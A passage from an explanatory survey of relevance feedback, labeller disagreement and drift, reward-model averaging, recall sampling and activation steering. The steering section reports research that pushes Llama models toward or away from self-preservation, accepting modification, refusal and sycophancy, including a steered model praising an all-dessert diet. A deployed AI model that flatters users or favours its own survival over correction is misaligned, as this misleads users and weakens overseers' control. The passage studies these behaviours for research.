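| gov2 (government web pages) | +6.5% | 9 | +9.8% | 26 |

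The limits helped most where ordinary feedback was least reliable. In another test, Collins-Thompson gave the method deliberately poor weights that favoured rare terms. On wt10g, these weights lowered average precision by 35.1 percent without the limits and by 6.1 percent with them.

An earlier version of the method, tested on four collections, produced the same average gain as ordinary feedback, 15 percent, but more than 60 percent fewer queries lost over a tenth of their average precision. For 17 percent of queries, no set of weights met all the conditions, so the software left those queries unchanged, including some that ordinary feedback would have improved greatly. The method also assumes that each word in a query stands for a separate part of what the user wants, which Collins-Thompson calls simplistic.

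### Keeping the original results

Software can also merge the original results with the revised ones, which is called *fusion*. Zighelnic and Kurland (2008), in *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*, found that fusion worked significantly better than the original query alone and was more robust than the revised query alone.

A common way to merge lists is to give each document 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and add up the points. Suppose a page about wild jaguars ranks 5th in the original list and 40th in the revised one. It gets 0.0254 points, slightly more than the 0.0247 for a car page that rose from 60th to 1st. Merging limits how far a bad revision can push down a page that did well at first. It takes little extra time, because the system has already run the original search. But it weakens good revisions, since a relevant page that contains none of the user's words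 will get points only from the revised list.

Another option is to use the revised query only when it seems unlikely to have drifted. In *A Framework for Selective Query Expansion*, Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft compared the language of the original and revised results to predict when the revised search had strayed from the query's original sense. In those cases, their software returned the original results.

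The 2003 workshop offers some support for this idea. Harman and Buckley report that feedback was more likely to help if the top documents from the first search stayed near the top in the second. The correlation between this stability and the gain from feedback was 0.29, so stability is a useful but far from reliable sign. How easy a question seemed hardly predicted the gain, with a correlation of 0.04. Feedback also hurt many questions that contained a rare word, perhaps because that word had already picked out the right documents.

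Comparing the two sets of results can't show that the original ones were wrong. If all ten of the first results are about cars, the revised query will find more cars and the lists will agree. The test may also reject some of the most useful revisions, because improving poor results requires changing them a lot.

### Checking each new example

A more direct approach is to check each document before using it as an example. If the user does the checking, this is ordinary relevance feedback, and the software no longer saves them that work. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to check the documents.

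Otero and Parapar (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, had a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, decide whether each of the top documents was relevant. The software then ran the RM3 feedback method on the ones Llama accepted. In one version, Llama saw only the short query. In another, it also saw the *narrative*, a written description of what counts as relevant that TREC gives to the people who judge documents. The software still searched with the short query. These are the average precision scores on three collections:

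| Documents used as examples | AP news | ROBUST04 | WT10G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2213 | 0.1829 | 0.1519 |
| Top results, unchecked | 0.2920 | 0.2004 | 0.1587 |
| Accepted by Llama from the query | 0.3002 | 0.2137 | 0.1720 |
| Accepted by Llama from the query and narrative | 0.3338 | 0.2390 | 0.2115 |
| Only those that people had judged relevant | 0.3845 | 0.2747 | 0.2831 |

Llama closed 9 to 18 percent of the gap between unchecked examples and truly relevant ones when given only the query, and 42 to 52 percent when given the narrative. Otero and Parapar also report that the narrative greatly reduced the number of queries that feedback made worse, though they give no counts. The comparison favours the version with the narrative because the other methods didn't have it. Few searchers would write one, either. Still, the results suggest that much of the difficulty lay in knowing what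 the searcher wanted. A stronger model might judge better from the query alone, but the word "jaguar" by itself doesn't show whether the user means the animal.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the checker keeps accepting the same kind of irrelevant document, the query will still drift. A similar problem can arise when a model learns from another model's judgments.

### Where the examples come from and how they are combined

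*A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi, 2026) compared several sources of examples on 13 collections covering subjects such as medicine, finance and news. It also varied the *feedback model*, the formula that combines the examples with the query. The experiments used BM25, which matches words, and two versions of the dense search system Contriever, one tuned on web search questions. A language model, Qwen3-14B, checked documents from the search results or, as in HyDE, wrote imaginary ones. Each search used up to eight examples.

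The table gives average scores with Rocchio's formula. The maximum score is 100, and relevant documents count for more when they are near the top of the first 20 results.

| Examples | BM25 | Contriever | Contriever, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| Top eight results, unchecked | 37.3 | 28.5 | 36.7 |
| Results that passed the check | 43.0 | 35.6 | 42.5 |
| Imaginary documents | 44.5 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
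| Checked results plus imaginary documents | 45.2 | 39.5 | 44.6 |

Unchecked feedback raised BM25's average slightly, but the score rose on six collections, fell on six and stayed the same on one. It lowered the average on both dense systems. With checked documents, BM25 improved on all 13 collections. RM3 did a little better than Rocchio's formula on unchecked documents. Its average for BM25 was 38.7, still well below the scores with checked documents.

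The formula mattered much less when the examples were good. With Contriever, replacing Rocchio's formula with a plain average of the query and the examples lowered the score from 28.5 to 26.1 for unchecked results and from 37.1 to 32.7 for imaginary documents. For checked results, the score barely changed, from 35.6 to 35.5. Rocchio's formula gave the query 40 percent of the weight in these tests, far more than the query gets in a plain average with eight examples. Anchoring therefore reduced the damage from unchecked examples but did not prevent it.

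The checker graded ten search results from 0 to 3, and the software kept those with the highest grade that any of them received. If all ten get a zero, they tie for the highest grade, and the software uses them even though they are irrelevant. The software can also choose only from what the first search found. When the checker graded about 20 results, checked documents did as well as imaginary ones with BM25, and beyond 40 they did better, but each search took longer. Using a stronger system for the first search also helped. BM25 with checked feedback scored 46.1 when the tuned version of Contriever supplied the candidates.

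Imaginary documents are unaffected by errors in the first results, since the model writes them without seeing those results. They were also the fastest of the language-model methods. But if the model misunderstands the query, they can still take it in the wrong direction.

### When a model rewords the query

The same risk arises when a language model rewrites a query in several ways and the software searches with every version. Each new version may find documents the original missed, or it may express a different question. V, Rathee and Anand tested this on short web passages in *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026). With one common rewriting method, the share of relevant passages found fell as the number of versions grew. With 50 versions, the method did worse than searching with the original query alone.

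Their own system, ReformIR, puts the results for all the versions into one pool and learns which versions to trust:

1. A simple formula estimates how useful each passage is, mainly from how well it matches the original query and each rewritten version.
2. A more accurate but slower model, called a *ranker*, scores the most promising passages against the original query.
3. The software adjusts the formula to fit the ranker's scores, so a version that brought in poor passages loses weight.
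4. It repeats the process with the next batch until it has used up a fixed number of ranker scores.

On the TREC queries from 2021, with five rewritten versions and 50 passages scored, the common method found 22.4 percent of the relevant passages, less than the 24.2 percent found by searching with only the original query. ReformIR found 29.9 percent using the same rewriting method. Merging the lists with equal weights hardly helped, at 22.6 percent, because the poor versions counted as much as the good ones.

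In one example, the user wanted to know the ingredients of an injection called Supartz. One rewritten version changed the question to what the ingredients were for, and ReformIR gave it little weight. The share of relevant passages found for the user's query rose from 26 to 36 percent.

ReformIR took only slightly longer than merging with equal weights, but it depends on having a good ranker. V and colleagues used MonoT5, which was trained on the same collection of web passages they tested on. Otero and Parapar also used MonoT5 to reorder search results, and it was the best method on that collection but did worse than other methods on the other three. ReformIR may therefore need a different ranker to do as well on other kinds of text.

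## Judges who disagree, change their minds or overestimate success

Choosing good examples and keeping a query from drifting are of little use if the labels are unreliable. Both depend on the labeller having one goal, keeping to it, and being able to tell whether the system has met it.

### Assessors who disagree

TREC normally has one person judge all the documents for a question. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined how much the results depend on who that person is. NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, had three people independently judge documents for each of 48 questions, using 14 assessors in all.

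The *overlap* between two assessors is the number of documents both marked as relevant, divided by the number marked as relevant by at least one of them. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) reports overlaps of 0.42 to 0.49, but only 0.33 when university students rejudged documents from a later TREC. If two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant and their overlap is 0.45, they have about 62 documents in common, and each has about 38 that the other rejected.

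Voorhees then ranked the search systems many times, using different combinations of the assessors' judgements. The rankings hardly changed. NIST reports an average correlation between them of 0.938 (Kendall's tau), which means about 97 percent of pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

The scores changed with the assessor, and Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, argues that only comparisons between systems are meaningful. Suppose one assessor finds eight relevant documents in system A's first ten results and five in system B's, while a stricter assessor finds six and four. They disagree about how good A is but agree that it is better than B. Averaging over 48 questions also helps, because one assessor's odd decisions on one question tend to offset another assessor's on a different question.

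Averaging doesn't help a system that has to learn what one person wants, because it treats the differences between assessors as noise when they are part of the goal. If the system learned the first assessor's goal perfectly and returned those 100 documents to the second, the second assessor would reject 38 of them and miss 38 others they wanted.

Even the rankings are less stable for systems that have learned from earlier judgements. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers rejudge short passages for 43 queries from TREC 2019. The queries came without narratives, so each researcher had to decide what the searcher meant. Two judges reached different but reasonable readings of a query asking for types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that result from cerebral palsy. One imagined a patient's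 sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and wanted only the specific types, so rejected nearly everything.

The correlation between rankings was still 0.897, but some systems did much worse under the new judgements, especially some built on large language models or trained to imitate them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of testing on the same data have fitted such systems to one set of opinions. They also used the original judgements to score the new judges as if they were search systems. The best combination of judges scored 0.81 out of 1, and the leading systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might only be better at predicting the original assessors' judgements.

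### What averaging hides

Developers usually combine many people's choices to train a single reward model. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell used the term *hidden context* for anything that affects those choices but is missing from the data, such as who was choosing or which criterion they had in mind. They showed that when there is hidden context, ordinary training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a response's average chance of beating the alternatives.

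Suppose 60 percent of the firm's customers prefer short replies to medium ones and medium ones to long ones. The other 40 percent like medium replies best and short ones least. A short reply beats either alternative 60 percent of the time. A medium reply beats a short one only 40 percent of the time but always beats a long one, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore gives medium replies the highest score, although most customers prefer short ones. This may be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose it deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the model learn a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range would indicate hidden disagreement.

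Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tried to learn how people's preferences differ. In their example, 51 percent of users prefer one answer to a question and 49 percent prefer another. A system that always gives the first answer disappoints 49 percent of users every time. One that gives each answer in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows each user's preference can satisfy them all.

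Their model gives every response a set of numbers, called *reward features*, which are the same for everyone. A person's score for the response is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that differ from person to person. The software learns the features from many people's comparisons, so the data has to record which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person was. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which takes a few comparisons. In their experiments with language models, the advantage over a single shared reward model grew with the number of people and with how much they disagreed. When people agree, the more flexible model may simply need more data.

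Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap between the error in training and the error on new users. More comparisons from the same people lower this limit only up to a point, and it goes to zero only as the number of people grows. For a fixed number of comparisons, it is lowest when each comes from a different person. This is a reason to recruit many people, but one comparison is very little evidence of a person's weights. A new user may also care about something that none of the features capture, which no choice of weights can fix.

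### Searchers who change course

Relevance feedback assumes that a person's information need stays the same throughout the search. In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) objected that many searches don't work like this. People often start with one reference or one part of a topic, and what they read changes their idea of what to look for. They also collect useful items along the way instead of getting them all in one final set, which Bates compared to picking berries scattered over bushes. She noted that in Salton's experiments it would have been "unfair" for a user to change the query after reading some of the documents.

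Her evidence came largely from studies of academics, and she extrapolated from it when she suggested that people in other settings search in similar ways. But if a searcher's need does change, correct labels can become misleading. Suppose someone marks pages about what jaguars eat, and those pages get them interested in how ranchers protect cattle. Rocchio's formula will keep adding the pages about diet to the average. The software could give recent labels more weight, but that would also give more weight to recent mistakes.

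### Whether a new label is an error or a discovery

Judges can change their standards even when the question stays the same. Sanderson and colleagues looked for pairs of almost identical documents that a TREC assessor had judged for the same question. If assessors only made random slips, they would be as likely to contradict themselves on pairs judged close together as on pairs judged far apart. In one collection of web pages, pairs with matching labels were on average 207 places apart in the judging order, while pairs with conflicting labels were 455 places apart. In a collection of government pages, the figures were 165 and 248.

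The researchers concluded that the assessors' idea of relevance had shifted as they worked. The shift mostly affected borderline cases. In the first collection, pairs that an assessor had marked once as irrelevant and once as highly relevant were only 221 places apart, so those conflicts look more like slips. The pattern doesn't show whether the later standard was better, since an assessor who forgot how strict they had been would produce the same pattern.

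People who grade the output of language models have a more specific reason to change their minds, which is that grading can change their criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine developers to build automatic checks for a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The developers graded some outputs as good or bad, and the software looked for checks that agreed with their grades. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were.

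Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. Another saw that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

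Later studies have found similar changes but differ on what they mean. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people mentioned some themes less often in their criteria once they were looking at actual outputs. It raises the possibility that people were reacting to those particular outputs, which would be a kind of overfitting.

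A label can therefore change for several reasons, and sometimes the change is just a slip. The developer who had never thought about hashtags still had the same goal, because an intended goal includes cases the person hasn't thought of, and the new label describes that goal better. The two who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have realised that they had been too strict, or they may have settled for what the model could do, as Taylor's library users adapted their questions to the files. The searcher who moved on to ranchers has a new goal, and their old labels were right for the previous one.

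To tell these apart, the firm could show the person the old case and the new one together, with the labels hidden, and ask for a decision and a reason. If the person wants to relabel the old case, the system should learn from the corrected label. If the person still wants different labels, the reason may reveal a feature the system has missed. Asking people to be consistent can hide this information. One of Shankar's participants twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match their earlier grades.

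Hidden repeats can show how often annotators change their labels. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, gave each of two annotators 80 items a second time without telling them. The annotators repeated their earlier labels on 61 and 67 of the 80. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which looks like noise. The other changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it. Two changes are too few to show a trend, but this annotator's share of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 also rose from 5.6 to 10.0 percent between two batches labelled on different days.

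*Who Drifted* (2026) uses a related check for AI judges, which can change without notice when their developers update them. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Since the items and labels stay the same, a shift in the scores means the judge has changed. With a human judge, the fixed labels would be that person's own earlier opinions, and a mismatch wouldn't show which opinion to trust.

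### Priorities that leave no trace

Even someone whose views never change may be unable to convey them through comparisons. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) studied people who have several priorities for how a system should make decisions. Some of these priorities apply to the decisions as a whole, such as making sure that nobody gets too little. Flanigan and Si proved that such a priority can leave the person's answers about individual cases unchanged.

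In their simplest example, a system has to give each of two equally valuable goods to one of two people, here called Ann and Ben. Suppose the person training it gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and favouring Ann a weight of 0.1. The fairness score is 1 if each person gets something and 0 otherwise. The score for favouring Ann is the share of the goods she gets.

| First good | Second good | Fairness | Ann's share | Weighted total |
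|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ann | Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben | Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system asks only, "Who should get the first good?" It is fairer to give it to whoever doesn't get the second good, but the question leaves open who that will be, so on balance fairness favours neither Ann nor Ben. Only the slight preference for Ann is left, so the person tends to answer "Ann". The same happens with the second good, and the system gives both to Ann. This allocation has a total of 0.10, while giving them one each would have a total of 0.95.

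Neither more comparisons of this kind nor a better learning method would help, because someone with no interest in fairness could give the same answers. The answers could differ only in how noisy they are, and the system can't tell that difference from ordinary inconsistency.

The proof assumes that the person gives equal weight to every way the system might handle the other cases. If the person assumed that Ben would get the second good, the answer would reflect fairness. The exact cancellation also depends on the example's symmetry. In less symmetrical cases, the priority affects the answers, but a system that treats each case separately can misread them. The firm would face this problem if it wanted customers in every region to get a fair share of its employees' time, because no decision about a single message can show that. It would have to compare whole sets of decisions or state the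 priority in words. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities directly.

They also object to forcing people to choose. A person may have no preference because nothing important is at stake, or may be torn because two strong priorities conflict, as when saving one's mother means letting 1,000 strangers die. A forced answer makes both cases look like a clear preference. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided could greatly reduce the number of questions needed.

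### Reading clicks as judgements

Search engines can avoid asking for labels by treating clicks as judgements, but people can only click on what they notice. In a study published in 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University tracked people's eyes as they used Google. People looked at the top results much more than at the lower ones. When the researchers secretly swapped the first two results, people still clicked more often on whichever came first. Because of this *position bias*, a click is weak evidence that a page is relevant, and a page without clicks may have gone unseen.

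The researchers found that clicks were more useful as comparisons. If someone skips the first two results and clicks on the third, they have probably seen all three and thought the third looked best. These comparisons agreed with human judges roughly 80 percent of the time, and the judges agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time. But the comparisons always favour a lower result over a higher one, so a system could fit all of them by reversing its ranking. Filip Radlinski and Joachims later proposed randomly swapping neighbouring results, so that each had the same chance of appearing above the other.

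In 2017 Joachims and colleagues described a way to correct for a result's position by giving more weight to clicks on results that people seldom look at. Suppose that in 1,000 searches, one page gets 300 clicks at rank 1, where everyone looks, and another gets 120 at rank 5, where one person in five looks. Of the people who saw each page, 30 percent clicked on the first and 60 percent on the second, so the second is probably the better page. The correction requires a good estimate of how often people look at each position, and it can't recover anything about pages that nobody saw.

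### Lawyers who believed they had found nearly everything

People can also label every document they see correctly and still be wrong about how well a search has gone. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's STAIRS system on just under 40,000 documents that a company was using to defend itself in a large lawsuit. The company's two main lawyers said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents on each issue. Two paralegals ran the searches and kept revising them until a lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

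Blair and Maron measured the results of 40 of the 51 requests. On average, 79 percent of the documents found were relevant, but the searches found only 20 percent of all the relevant documents. To estimate what was missing, they drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents. They mixed these samples with ordinary results so the lawyers didn't know which they were judging. Since they sampled only some parts of the collection, they may have missed relevant documents elsewhere, in which case the true figure would be lower than 20 percent. In *STAIRS redux* (1996), Blair identified five main kinds of uncertainty in such estimates.

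STAIRS found documents that contained particular words, and the lawyers couldn't predict all the words people had used. Critics of the company wrote about an "accident", but employees who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The missing documents were therefore not a random selection, and some may have been among the most important. In another search, the researchers found that people had called the same device by at least five names, including "trap correction", "wire warp" and "air truck". They were still finding new names when they ran out of time after more than 40 hours.

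Adding words to a query made the search find fewer relevant documents when a document had to contain all of them. Blair and Maron give an example in which the searcher has a 60 percent chance of thinking of one word and a 50 percent chance of thinking of another. The first word has a 70 percent chance of appearing in a relevant document, and the second has a 60 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the search finds 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13 percent, of the relevant documents.

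The lawyers had no easy way to notice the problem. They saw only what the system returned, and most of that was relevant. They were good at recognising relevant documents, and their judgements were almost perfectly consistent when the researchers showed them some of the same sets again. But nobody could remember everything in 350,000 pages. When the lawyers searched for themselves, they didn't clearly do better than the paralegals. On five requests, they found 15.2 percent of the relevant documents and the paralegals found 10.7 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

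Modern search software can match words with similar meanings, so the 20 percent figure isn't a guide to how well such software performs today. It might still miss a private nickname such as "air truck".

### Sampling what the system left out

The remedy is to check a random sample of what the system rejected. Suppose a search finds 500 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. If 1 percent of a sample of the discarded documents are relevant, the search missed about 1,000. Recall is then 500/(500 + 1,000), or about 33 percent. It is this low because the 1 percent applies to so many documents.

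The reliability of the estimate depends on the size of the sample. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Documents sampled | Relevant ones among them | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25 to 5,400 | 8% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 480 to 1,830 | 21% to 51% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 810 to 1,220 | 29% to 38% |

Finding no relevant documents in a sample can also be misleading. If 1 percent of the discarded documents are relevant, a random sample of 300 still has about a 5 percent chance of containing none.

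Mistakes by the judge matter a lot when relevant documents are rare. Someone who wrongly marks one irrelevant document in 100 as relevant would mark about ten in a sample of 1,000, even if the search had missed nothing. A second person should therefore check the documents marked as relevant, without knowing what the first decided. The firm could check the messages its system answered automatically in the same way, because it has them all on file.

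No list of a language model's possible outputs exists, so the developer has to generate the sample. The prompts should be a random selection of those the model will receive. Prompts written by the developer may leave out the same cases that the training examples did, and before release nobody knows exactly what users will ask. The model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the developer should sample its outputs with the settings that users will have. This gives an estimate of how often the model fails on prompts like these, which may no longer hold if the developer retrains the model or people start using it differently.

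Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one output in 10,000 is bad, a developer would have to check about 30,000 outputs and find no failures. A system that produces a million outputs a day could still produce up to 100 bad ones daily. Developers can find failures faster by looking where they expect them, as Blair and Maron did. This can show that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

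Sampling the model's outputs also can't reveal good answers it never gives, which are the closest equivalent to the documents the lawyers missed. If the firm's chatbot never offers a refund, its managers could approve every reply in a sample without realising that some customers needed one. To find that out, they would need replies from another source, such as experienced employees who answer the same messages without seeing what the chatbot wrote.

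## Steering vectors as feedback inside a model

Relevance feedback changes the query but not the documents. A steering vector applies much the same feedback to a language model while it writes, by adding the difference between wanted and unwanted examples to the model's activations.

### Building a vector from pairs

The best-known method is *contrastive activation addition*, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested on two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Suppose a developer wants a model to accept changes to itself more readily. One of the questions in their data tells the model that people would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The method has four steps:

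1. Write out each question twice, once followed by the letter of the wanted answer and once by the letter of the other answer.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the unwanted activation from the wanted one in each pair, and average these differences over all the pairs. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. When the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of v to its activation at that layer, for every token after the prompt.

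If a is the model's own activation and λ is the multiplier, the last step is

new activation = a + λv

A negative multiplier pushes the model away from the behaviour. The model's weights don't change, and making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

The researchers tried every layer and found that steering had the most effect around layer 13 in the smaller model. They then tested each vector on 50 new questions. The table shows the average probability that the larger model gave to the answer matching the behaviour.

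| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the last vector didn't work on these questions, but it did work in free conversation with the smaller model. Asked about eating only dessert for every meal, the model called this a great idea when the researchers added the vector multiplied by two, and declined to recommend it when they subtracted the same amount.

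### Rocchio's formula term by term

The vector v is the wanted average minus the unwanted average, so steering can be written in the same form as Rocchio's formula:

new activation = 1 × own activation + λ × wanted average − λ × unwanted average

| Rocchio's formula | Contrastive activation addition |
|---|---|
| Original query, with weight α | The model's own activation, with weight 1 |
| Average of relevant documents, with weight β | Average activation of wanted examples, with weight λ |
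| Average of non-relevant documents, with weight γ | Average activation of unwanted examples, with weight λ |
| Revised query | Changed activation |

This correspondence is an inference from the two formulas, and Panickssery and colleagues don't claim it. *Pseudo Relevance Feedback with Deep Language Models and Dense Retrievers* (2021) provides an intermediate case from search research. It applied Rocchio's formula, without the negative part, to query vectors from a language model, but used the revised vectors to rank existing passages, not to change how the model wrote.

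Search systems usually give non-relevant documents a small weight, but steering gives unwanted examples the same weight as wanted ones. This suits matched pairs, where both examples ask the same question but give different answers, because subtracting one from the other at full weight removes whatever they share. In the jaguar example, the word "jaguar" disappeared from the difference of averages for the same reason, and the original query was needed to restore it. In steering, the model's own activation supplies the shared content, because it already represents the user's question.

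There is a similar parallel in the theory. Rocchio arrived at a difference of averages by trying to separate relevant documents from the rest. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, started from another aim. They looked for the one vector that, when added to each unwanted activation, brings it as close as possible to its wanted partner. Let d be the difference within a pair and m the average of all the differences. For any vector v,

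average of |d − v|² = |m − v|² + average of |d − m|²

The last term is the same for every v, and the term before it is zero when v equals m, so the average difference is the best choice. In tests of seven behaviours on a Llama chat model, it also gave higher accuracy than three other ways of computing a vector from the same pairs. But the proof concerns distances between activations, not what the model writes, and the vector that is best on average may be wrong for a particular question.

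Developers don't always have matched unwanted examples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, subtracting the average of the whole dataset from the average of the wanted examples. If the wanted examples make up a share p of the dataset, the result is (1 − p) times the difference between their average and the average of the rest, so the vector has the same direction but is shorter. Subtracting the overall average resembles counting every unmarked document in a collection as non-relevant. But the rest of the dataset may differ from the wanted examples in many ways, and all of those differences go into the vector.

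### Where the comparison with search breaks down

Steering changes the computation that produces the text, so a bad steering vector can garble the answer, and the user sees only that one answer. A bad search query can rank the wrong documents first, but it doesn't change the documents themselves, and the searcher can look further down the list.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. As the multiplier rose, the behaviour usually became stronger and then weaker, while the answers became steadily less coherent and less relevant. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers told a model what part to play. They tested multipliers as high as 20, so the steering average may understate the coherence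 possible with a well-chosen multiplier. Panickssery and colleagues also found that large multipliers made the text worse, so they limited theirs.

In search, the documents supply the content, but a steered model has to produce its own. Bas and Novak found that steering scored slightly higher than a plain instruction to the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). A vector can make a model sound more outgoing, but it seems to be a poor way to get the model to produce facts about Curie's life.

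The two methods also differ in whether a vector's effect depends on the input. In search, a document's score is a sum of products, so adding a vector v to any query changes the score of document D by v · D. If feedback adds "cat" to two queries with the same weight, a page about cats gains equally in both searches. In a language model, the layers after the steered one process the vector together with the rest of the text, so the same vector can make the wanted answer more likely for one question and less likely for another.

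The method also doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies as a major limitation. It pushes the model towards refusal by the same amount whether the model was about to refuse or to help.

### How a confound gets into the vector

Suppose a developer wants a vector for some trait, such as politeness, and measures each example on two scales, one for the trait and one for length. The wanted examples average 1 on the trait and 0.8 on length, because the polite answers happen to be long. The unwanted examples average 0 on both. The developer then replaces the unwanted examples with ones of matching length:

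| | Trait, unmatched | Length, unmatched | Trait, matched | Length, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted average | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Unwanted average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Steering vector | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The first vector is politeness plus 0.8 times length. With a multiplier of 2, it adds 2 units of politeness and 1.6 units of length, and any multiplier that adds politeness also adds length. The second vector adds only politeness.

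Adding more unmatched pairs of the same kind leaves the length component at 0.8. With 90 unmatched pairs and 10 matched ones, it is still 0.72. In the firm's case, one label on a discriminating example could rule out a candidate goal, but averaging only blends the goals in proportion to the examples. To cancel the length component without replacing the first pairs, the developer needs to add pairs with short polite answers and long rude ones.

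The average of the differences within pairs always equals the difference between the two group averages. Pairing therefore doesn't itself change the arithmetic, and two unpaired groups with the same average length would work just as well. Pairs help because a carefully made pair also matches on features the developer never thought to measure.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a confound of this kind. A vector meant to make people in generated pictures look older also changed their gender when the examples contrasted phrases such as "young woman" and "old man". The remedy was to have a language model write balanced pairs and to use only the activations at the words that express the concept.

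*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which a vector meant to capture good reasoning mainly captured a preference for one label. The model had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If a model's mistakes fall mostly under one label, subtracting its failures from its successes largely subtracts one label from the other. Computing the vector by a different method gave the same result, so the fault was in the examples. One suggested remedy is to include both labels equally among the successes and the failures.

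Developers can also match examples deliberately from the start. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. A method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead cleans the vector afterwards. It looks for the part of the activations that varies a lot with the target concept and little with other concepts, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies there. On four benchmarks and three open models, it did better than other methods that compute a vector by formula. One test introduced a known confound by oversampling certain examples. With a confound that occurs naturally, how well the method works may depend on whether the developer's comparison concepts include anything like it.

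### Answers that move the wrong way

Because an average improvement can hide many failures, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at questions one at a time in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that matches the target behaviour and subtracted its raw score for the other answer. They repeated this with the vector scaled by seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The vector works as intended on that question if the line rises and has the opposite effect if it falls.

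In several of the datasets, the vector made the wanted answer less likely for almost half the questions, though this didn't always change the model's answer. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the effect on these questions.

Part of the cause was the form of the answers. The researchers balanced the examples so that the wanted answer was A as often as B and, where it applied, yes as often as no. Steering still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and which one varied by dataset. Balancing the examples keeps the letter out of the average, as with length in the table above, but it can't make the later layers respond equally well to the vector whether the wanted answer is A or B.

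The researchers also tested the vectors after adding instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompt. Vectors that worked well with the original prompt tended to work well with the changed ones (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). The vectors carried over somewhat less well when the two prompts made the unsteered model behave differently, though this link was weak. The link matters because people often use steering to get behaviour a model doesn't normally show.

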